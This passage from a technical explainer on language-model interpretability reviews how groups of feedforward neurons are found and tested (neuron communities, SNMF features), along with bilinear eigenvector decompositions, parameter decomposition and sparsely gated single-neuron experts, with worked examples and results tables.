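| The six community neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The intact model gave its top token an average probability of 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is large. A divergence of 4.99 means that the tokens the intact model predicts become about 147 times less likely, on a geometric average. For "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top token is "essential", at 0.75. Without the community, the top token is "crucial", at 0.33, which fits the meaning but is ungrammatical after "an".

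Removing the six neurons hurt the prediction more than removing all but four of the 86,016. Without the six, the other neurons in these layers must on balance make the prediction worse, perhaps by promoting words like "crucial" that fit the sentence.

Zeroing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged, but this is a weak control because most neurons contribute little on any one prompt. Six high-scoring neurons from outside the community would be a better control. The behaviour is also a favourable test for a method that uses only the last token, because that token is the word that matters.

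### Why removing one neuron does so little

To see what each of the six neurons contributes, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts where the community had passed its tests. They kept the four always-on neurons active and set everything else in the six layers to zero.

| Community neurons that stay active | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
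| Only 14.11888 and 5.3846 | 0.07 |
| Only 5.3846 and 12.14182 | About 0.2 |
| All except 14.11888 and 5.3846 | 0.65 |
| Only 14.11888 | 0.68 |
| All except 14.11888, 5.3846 and 12.14182 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 14.11888 produces most of the effect on its own, yet the other five produce almost as large an effect without it as with it. Anyone who removed the neurons one at a time in this experiment would have concluded that none of them mattered. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which the neurons make unequal and partly interchangeable contributions.

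Neurons can produce this pattern without compensating for one another. Suppose the rest of the model favours words starting with a consonant by 4 logits, and each of six neurons adds 1.5 logits in favour of vowels. The probability of a vowel is then 99.3% with all six neurons, 97.1% with five, 62.2% with three and 1.8% with none. The divergence from the full group is 0.01 with five, 0.44 with three and 3.95 with none. Removing one neuron barely changes the probability because the other five still favour vowels by 3.5 logits overall. Measuring the logits as well as the probabilities would show whether the real neurons' effects simply add up or whether later neurons respond to what earlier ones write.

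Other communities are less redundant. Seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, and removing just one of them, 23.6134, raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### What the communities do

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities. The examples below show how the top prediction changes when they remove one, with probabilities in brackets.

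| Function | Neurons | End of the prompt | Intact model | Community removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" | "are" (1.00) | "is" (0.65) |
| Detect a plural "-s" | 9 | "Finally, some NGOs" | "are" (0.13) | "leaders" (0.53) |
| Promote "each other" | 6 | "farmers often come together to help" | "each" (0.81) | "their" (0.67) |
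| Copy a name | 7 | "malware camouflages as Delta.exe … should check the" | "Delta" (1.00) | "location" (0.85) |
| Multiply | 42 | "Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x" | "47" (1.00) | "43" (0.51) |
| Suppress "fraction" | 2 | "we could conceivably give" | "fractions" (0.21) | "fractions" (0.74) |

The multiplication community also works for division and for converting kilometres to miles. Another community of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 does addition.

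Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify 5,281 communities, all from γ = 256. Common phrases made up 42.3%, and another 19.5% suppressed particular tokens. Grammar made up only 2.9% of the communities but 15.3% of the prompts that the classified communities explain, because a rule such as the one for "an" applies very often. Retrieval and computation (including copying, recalling facts and arithmetic) made up 3.7% of the communities and 2.9% of the prompts. Shilov and colleagues caution that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad. If the labels are roughly right, most communities adjust the choice of a word, and few perform anything like the steps in the capitals question.

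### One prompt in ten

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7% when a single community had to pass in at least four layers together, and to 3.3% when it had to pass in at least twelve. Using only communities of at most 16 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could still explain at least one layer on about 6.7% of prompts.

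Here, "explained" means only that a community accounts for what certain layers add to the prediction at the last token, as judged by the two thresholds. The community may not account for the whole prediction, and how its neurons work together may still be unknown. A prompt also has many chances to count as explained, because several communities may be eligible and each can pass on any of several sets of layers.

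A baseline from a smaller experiment helps show how much these chances matter. Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, so every community kept its size and its layers but got different members. The shuffled communities covered 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. A shuffled community can probably pass in one layer by chance if it contains the one neuron that matters there, so the single-layer figure doesn't show that all of a community's members belong together. The counts for four and twelve layers are better evidence of this, but a shuffled baseline for them would make the comparison much clearer.

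The same experiment showed that strong activation is a poor guide to importance. When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone, the resulting communities covered 2.72% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled ones. Ranking neurons by the length of their contributions gave only 2.74%. Importance evidently depends on the direction of a contribution and on what later layers do with it, and the gradient accounts for both.

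The reasons 90% of prompts remain unexplained are less clear. Some predictions may depend on thousands of neurons. Others may depend on a small group that the search missed because too few prompts needed it, the scores did not identify its members, or the Leiden algorithm split them up. Shilov and colleagues therefore say that 10.3% is not an upper limit.

The tests can also exclude a prompt. If no tested set of layers changes the prediction enough when removed, layer necessity fails and no community can pass. A community also fails the necessity test if other neurons can do the same job. This happens with "to give you an", where the model can complete the common expression without the six neurons. Reporting coverage only for prompts that pass layer necessity would separate predictions that don't depend much on the tested layers from those that no known community explains.

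Shilov and colleagues speculate that training forms small, dedicated groups of neurons for frequent computations that need an exact answer, such as agreement or closing a bracket, because this may reduce interference from other functions. But their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily, so we can't tell from the list of communities whether this explanation is right.

### The always-on neurons, zero ablation and the last token

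The sufficiency test keeps the four always-on neurons active, so the "an" experiment leaves ten neurons active, not six. The always-on neurons aren't sufficient alone, since the median divergence is 3.15 when only they remain, but what they contribute is unexplained. They might supply a nearly constant amount that later layers depend on, in which case a community could work only when they are active.

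This matters because Shilov and colleagues use zero ablation. Zeroing neurons also removes the constant amounts they add, which could sum to something large across tens of thousands of neurons. That makes the sufficiency test harder for a community to pass but the necessity tests easier, because part of the harm may come from an unusual residual stream and not from losing information about the current prompt. Repeating the three tests with mean ablation, as in the agreement experiments, would show how many of the results depend on zeroing.

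Leaving out the last two layers excludes neurons with some of the most direct effects on the output. In OLMo-7B, for example, the "again" neuron and the two confidence neurons are all in the last layer. Looking only at the last token is a broader limitation, because it misses neurons that act only at earlier positions. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 at their own positions before others add them at the equals sign, and Shilov and colleagues could find only the neurons that do the addition.

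The scores also ignore signs, so a neuron that supports the prediction and one that opposes it can end up in the same community. A gated neuron that does one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative is likewise a single point in the graph. Giving each neuron two points, one per sign, would be a simple way to check how often this matters.

### Weighted groups from matrix factorisation

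A different way to find groups without a chosen task is to look for neurons that are active together, regardless of their effect on the prediction. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, do this with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, or SNMF. They record the activations of one feedforward layer at n token positions and put them in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per position. They then look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

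A ≈ ZY

Each of the k columns of Z is a feature, which gives every neuron a positive or negative weight. Each entry of Y is the amount of one feature at one position. These entries can't be negative, so the method can only add features together.

For example, take three neurons and two features, (2, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 3). A position with one unit of the first feature and half a unit of the second has the activations (2, 0.5, 1.5). The second neuron belongs to both features, with opposite signs.

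Each feature also has a direction in the residual stream. Because the layer's output is linear in the activations, a feature with weights z_j writes in the direction

f = Σ_j z_j o_j

where o_j is neuron j's output vector. The layer output is then approximately the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its coefficient in Y. Shafran and colleagues write this for an ungated layer, but it works in the same way for a gated one.

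To find Z and Y, the method repeatedly holds Y fixed and solves for the best Z, then holds Z fixed and adjusts Y while keeping it nonnegative. In each round, it also sets all but the largest 1% of the weights in each feature to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves about 143 neurons per feature.

Shafran and colleagues trained the features on only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. The method needs no labels, but the choice of sentences limits which features it can find. They also tried at most 500 features per layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that systematic large-scale comparisons with SAEs remain limited.

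### Steering with the features

To test what the features do, Shafran and colleagues amplified them one at a time while Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B continued the text "I think that". They tried each feature and its negative at seven strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for fluency and for how clearly they expressed the feature's concept. The researchers kept the best result for each feature.

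SNMF features did better than features from publicly available SAEs in every layer tested. They also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on unrelated sentences from the average on sentences about a chosen concept. A small SAE trained on the same 200 sentences also did worse than SNMF, but that comparison is less informative because SAEs normally learn from far more text.

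In later layers, a language model wrote each concept's description from the tokens that the feature's direction promotes or suppresses most. Amplifying that direction will produce more of those tokens, so a good steering score in these layers partly reflects how coherent the token list is. The SAE features got their descriptions the same way, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the problem. Steering also shows what happens when a group of neurons is unusually active, whereas the tests for communities show whether the model depends on a group at its normal activations.

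### Shared neurons for the days of the week

The features for the seven days of the week share many neurons, and each day also has some of its own. Saturday and Sunday share more neurons with each other than with the other five days. Shafran and colleagues amplified these groups of neurons separately in GPT-2 Large, an ungated model, and measured how the logits of the day names changed.

| Amplified neurons | Change for that day | Changes for the other days |
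|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared by all seven | | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day |

The shared neurons raise every day of the week by a similar amount, so they don't strongly favour any one day. Each day's own neurons separate it from the others. The Tuesday neurons do this mainly by lowering the other six days, and they barely raise "Tuesday".

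Shafran and colleagues looked for similar hierarchies in gated models by applying SNMF a second time, to the features themselves. This produced broad parent features with narrower children. For each child, they took the ten tokens it promoted most and checked how many were among the parent's top 50. The share was 46% in Llama-3.1-8B and 37% in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 5% and 0% for unrelated features. They consider this strong evidence that the hierarchy exists in the model and is not an artefact of SNMF. But the second factorisation builds parents that help to reconstruct their children, so the two would probably promote some of the same tokens anyway. Parents made by combining random sets of features would be a stricter baseline.

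### How the two kinds of group differ

| | Neuron communities | SNMF features |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for grouping neurons | They often affect predictions on the same prompts | They are often active together |
| Layers | Up to 30 | One |
| Weights on neurons | None | Positive or negative |
| Shared neurons | Only between communities from different values of γ | Yes |
| Main test | Remove the group, or keep only the group | Amplify the group |

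At any one value of γ, the Leiden algorithm has to put each neuron shared by the weekdays in a single community, either with one of the days or in a separate group. SNMF can include the neuron in the features for all seven days. But SNMF works on one layer at a time, so it would divide the "an" community into six unrelated pieces.

SNMF also depends on the arbitrary scale of each neuron's activations. It puts more weight on reconstructing the rows of A for neurons with larger scales, and is more likely to keep those neurons among a feature's top 1%. Multiplying each row by the length of the neuron's output vector before the factorisation would remove this dependence. The attribution scores used to find the communities don't depend on the scale.

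Other activation-based methods make different assumptions about what a group looks like. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) treats neuron outputs like signals from a brain scan and separates them into patterns that vary independently. Keeping less than a tenth of the feedforward neurons preserved the original model's performance. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, a tenth would still be about 46,000 neurons, far more than any community contains. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models activations as a collection of local regions, each with a few directions, instead of assuming one fixed direction per concept.

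## Other ways to split the layer into parts that sum

Neuron communities and SNMF features are groups of neurons, so they start from the same sum as single neurons do. That sum is exact, needs no training, and works on any existing gated model. Since 2024, researchers have tried other splits in the hope of finding simpler parts, but each requires changing the architecture, training a second network, or accepting some approximation error.

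### Squares in place of products

A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the activation function:

FF(x) = Σ_i (g_i·x)(u_i·x) o_i

Sharkey suggested in 2023 that bilinear layers would be easier to interpret, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) introduced a way to split them into eigenvectors. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on image classifiers and small language models.

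The method needs a direction d in the layer's output, such as the unembedding vector of a token. The amount that the layer writes along d is

d·FF(x) = Σ_i (d·o_i)(g_i·x)(u_i·x) = xᵀQx

with

Q = ½ Σ_i (d·o_i)(g_i u_iᵀ + u_i g_iᵀ)

The order of the two factors doesn't affect their product, so averaging both orders makes Q symmetric without changing the result. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_j and perpendicular eigenvectors v_j, which we can scale to length 1. This gives another exact sum:

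d·FF(x) = Σ_j λ_j (v_j·x)²

Each term depends only on how far x extends along one direction, and no term mixes two eigenvectors.

Take a single neuron with g = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and d·o = 1. Its activation is x₁x₂. The matrix Q has zeros on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere, so its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. The sum becomes

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

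At x = (2, 1), this is 9/4 − 1/4 = 2. At (2, 0), the two terms are 1 and −1, so they cancel. The double-checking neuron described earlier had the same two reading vectors. Its positive eigenvector is the direction of the concept, and its negative eigenvector is the direction along which the neuron subtracts its output vector.

For one neuron, two squares are no simpler than one product, but the method helps when several neurons compute parts of the same function. Suppose two neurons have the same output vector and the same input vector, (1, 1), but their gate vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). At x = (3, −1), their activations are 6 and −2, so they partly cancel. Their sum is (x₁ + x₂)², which is 4 here, and a single eigenvector describes both neurons.

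However, each output direction d has its own eigenvectors. For a layer with 2,048 neurons and a 512-dimensional stream, covering every output direction could take 512 eigenvectors for each of 512 basis directions, or 262,144 terms. The eigenvectors therefore give a shorter description than the neurons only if a few of them account for most of the output.

### From handwritten digits to negation

Pearce and colleagues first trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on images of handwritten digits. They used each digit's unembedding vector as d. A small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by 0.01%. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, and the next two detect the bottom part.

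The top eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. This is encouraging because individual neurons often fail to match across training runs, as in the image experiments in the first section. The eigenvectors also affect the models' answers. When Pearce and colleagues turned them into patterns and added these to the images, accuracy fell much more than with shuffled versions of the patterns.

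A public interpretability challenge provided a case with a known answer. The classifier had to label an image "true" if it resembled a particular "1" or its negative, with black and white swapped. A bilinear model trained on this task had one large eigenvalue, and the rest were close to zero. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue computed the required similarity. The task suits this method unusually well, because squaring the match between an image and an eigenvector gives a large value for both the "1" and its negative.

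Language models are harder because the unembedding vectors are less useful as output directions in a deep model, so Pearce and colleagues used SAE features instead. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one output feature promotes positive words such as "good" after a negation. It responds when the stream contains both a negation and an expectation of negative words, and hardly at all to either one alone. Its two largest eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66, which are almost equal and opposite, as they are for x₁x₂. The activation predicted from only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the real one, or 0.76 on tokens where the feature was active.

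Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they tested many other features in three language models. One eigenvector predicted a feature's activation with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. These correlations cover only tokens where the feature was active, and a correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained.

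The result also depends on the SAE. Training one SAE 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. So although the eigenvectors come from the weights alone, whether a few of them are enough depends on which output directions a researcher chooses. An eigenvector also isn't guaranteed to represent one concept, because eigenvectors for the same output have to be perpendicular and related concepts may not be.

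### Why SwiGLU has no fixed eigenvectors

A quadratic form xᵀQx can't reproduce a SwiGLU neuron's activation, because the form has the same value at x and −x. With g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), the neuron's activation is 1.762 at (2, 1) but 0.238 at (−2, −1).

The two activations average exactly 1, which is half the bilinear product. The average is half the product for every SwiGLU neuron, because the sigmoid factors inside Swish add up to 1 for gate values of z and −z. The eigenvectors of the halved product therefore describe the part of the neuron's response that is the same for x and −x. They leave out the rest, which is 0.762 at (2, 1) and too large to ignore. Freezing each sigmoid at its current value, as RelP does, would give an exact Q for one token, but the eigenvectors would change from token to token.

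One solution is to train bilinear models from the start. In Shazeer's earlier comparison, they performed almost as well as SwiGLU. In Pearce and colleagues' small story models, the bilinear version reached a loss of 1.337 and SwiGLU reached 1.321 after the same number of passes through the data. With equal training time, SwiGLU reached 1.336, nearly the same as the bilinear version.

Another solution is to convert an existing model. Pearce and colleagues replaced Swish with z × sigmoid(βz) in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and lowered β from 1 to 0 during further training. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the layer is bilinear. After 400 million tokens, a small fraction of the 3 trillion used in the original training, the loss was about 0.05 higher than after the same extra training with β kept at 1, which is about 5% higher perplexity. But the converted model has different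 weights, so its eigenvectors may not explain how the original model worked.

### Splitting the weights of a language model

A different approach keeps the architecture and splits the weight matrices. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a report from Goodfire, write each matrix as

W = Σ_c p_c q_cᵀ + Δ

Each component c maps an input x to (q_c·x) p_c, reading along the direction q_c and writing along p_c. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small.

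Splitting W_in into its rows is a special case in which each component writes to a single neuron. A learned component can write to many neurons, and there can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns. The method also works on attention layers, where most of the learned query and key components spread across several attention heads.

Components that sum to the weights don't give contributions that sum to the layer output. Suppose two components of W_in add 2 and −3 to the input of a ReLU neuron. The neuron receives −1 and outputs 0. Separately, the components would produce outputs of 2 and 0, which sum to 2. In a gated layer, multiplying the gate and input values would mix the components further. A component of W_in therefore doesn't add a fixed vector to the residual stream. To find out what it does, one has to remove it and run the model again.

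Training uses such removals. A separate network gives every component an importance between 0 and 1 at each token position. Training can scale a component by any factor between its importance and 1, so it can remove a component with an importance of 0 entirely but must leave one with an importance of 1 unchanged. The components and the importance network are trained together to keep the model's predictions unchanged while marking as few components as possible as important. An additional penalty discourages components that are important on many inputs.

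The shrinking is sometimes random and sometimes adversarial, meaning an optimiser looks for the combination that does the most damage. Suppose one component raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3, so both have to count as important.

Without this requirement, the method could create a separate component for every training text and mark only that component as important for that text. The predictions would be right, but the components would effectively be a lookup table and wouldn't explain how the model works.

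### How well the components hold up

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 components were ever in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token position. The table shows the model's loss when it runs on different sets of components without the remainder Δ.

| Components in use | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 |
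| All components | 2.72 |
| Important components and random fractions of the rest | 2.84 |
| Only components with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |

The components reproduce the weights well, but the short description of each token is only approximate. A loss of 2.94 means about 26% higher perplexity than the original model, which reached that loss after 11.8% of its training compute.

The components also fail under stronger attacks. When the optimiser took 20 steps to find a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant components, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. With 320 steps it was 40.2, compared with about 67 when every weight matrix is set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, because many inactive components may each add a little noise that normally cancels out, and an adversary can remove just the ones that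 push in one direction. But they expected better results and don't know how much robustness is enough.

A small set of components can support a prediction when all the others are removed but fail when some of them are kept. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six components that raise this to 0.895 when all the others are removed. The six form two understandable paths. One carries the information that the princess is female, and the other uses "lost" to predict a pronoun. But when an adversary chose which of the other components to keep, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set chosen to resist such attacks had 150 components, and the probability still dropped to 0.443.

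The sufficiency tests for agreement, addition and "an" in earlier sections removed all the neurons outside the circuit together, which is only one of many possible combinations. Passing such a test doesn't show that the removed neurons are irrelevant in the intact model, since some may promote other answers while others suppress them.

Bushnaq and colleagues mainly compared their components with transcoders, not with the model's own neurons. Replacing all four feedforward layers with their components raised the loss less than replacing them with equally sparse transcoders, but this advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on the same objective. A more robust advantage is that the number of components in use stayed about the same when they varied the number available from half to four times the original, whereas larger transcoders tend to split a broad feature into several narrow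 ones.

Components can also be edited directly. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the write direction of one component that is active at the start of emoticons, so that the model completed them with "o", as in a surprised face. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights, had fewer side effects than this manual edit when trained on 947 examples. When trained on ten, it had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby tokens but more on text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because several components seemed to deal only with them, so other edits may be harder.

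The main drawback is the computation needed for training. Based on its published dimensions, the importance network has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. That model has ungated GELU layers, so it is unclear how well the components would work in a SwiGLU model, where two of the three matrices feed into a product.

### Selecting a few neurons per token

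The third approach keeps neurons as the parts but makes almost all of them contribute exactly zero. In a Swish layer, by contrast, nearly every neuron contributes at least a little. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, designed a mixture-of-experts layer in which each expert is a single neuron without an activation function. Its output is

FF(x) = Σ_(i selected) s_i(x)(u_i·x) o_i

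where s_i(x) is the neuron's gating weight. A gating network scores all the neurons and keeps the eight with the highest scores. The full layer adds up several such selections, which run in parallel.

Suppose the network selects two neurons at x = (2, 1). The first has u = (0, 1), o = (1, 0) and a gating weight of 0.5, so it contributes (0.5, 0). The second has u = (−1, 0), o = (0, 1) and a gating weight of 0.3, so it contributes (0, −0.6). The output is (0.5, −0.6). For fixed gating weights, the layer is a matrix, here with rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.3, 0). The layer is still nonlinear, because a different x changes the gating weights and can change which neurons the network selects.

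To select neurons with little computation, the gating network produces two short lists of scores and identifies each neuron by one entry from each list. Two lists of 1,000 scores are enough for a million neurons. In Schug's largest models, each token uses less than 0.1% of the feedforward parameters.

Schug trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters on four compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. He compared his layer with an ungated GELU layer, SwiGLU, a mixture of large experts, and PEER, an earlier design that also uses single-neuron experts but gives them an activation function. Schug's layer had competitive perplexity at every budget, and he reports that replacing the other feedforward layers with it improved perplexity. These budgets are much smaller than those of current frontier models. Layers that use the same number of operations can also take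 different amounts of time to train, because today's chips are much better at dense matrix multiplication than at fetching scattered neurons.

Removing the activation function from the neurons lowered perplexity. At the largest budget, a model with 1.2 billion parameters reached 18.19 without one, compared with 20.64 with Swish, 20.84 with GELU and 21.09 with ReLU. The selection step evidently provides enough nonlinearity in this design.

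The evidence that the layer is easier to interpret is weaker. Schug trained a four-layer model on children's stories and compared the gating weights at different tokens. Names and punctuation marks formed separate clusters, with pronouns near the names. The gating weights at "dog" resembled those at other animals, such as "kitten" and "mouse". For "wore", even the closest matches were not very similar and had no obvious connection.

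We should expect some of this similarity in any such layer, because the gating network takes the residual stream as input, and tokens with similar streams tend to get similar gating weights. Finding the nearest neighbours in the stream itself would show whether the selected neurons add any information beyond it. The comparison also treats the selected neurons as one combination, so it doesn't show that any single neuron has a clear meaning.

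Schug's intervention is more informative because it changes only the selection and the gating weights. He took prompts such as "The turtle was", which is often followed by "slow" in the stories, and replaced the gating weights with those from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the prediction towards the other noun's adjective. The effect was moderate, and larger when he replaced the weights at the noun than at "was". Replacing them in all four layers had a much larger effect than replacing them in any one layer. The choice of neurons therefore helps the model recall facts about the noun, although other parts of the model must carry some of the same information.

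With so few neurons active, a researcher could list every nonzero contribution at a token, which is impractical for the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. But the list doesn't explain why the gating network chose those neurons, and that choice now largely determines which neurons contribute, as act(g_i·x) does in a SwiGLU neuron. The layer also has to be part of the model from the start of training, so it can't help explain an existing SwiGLU model.
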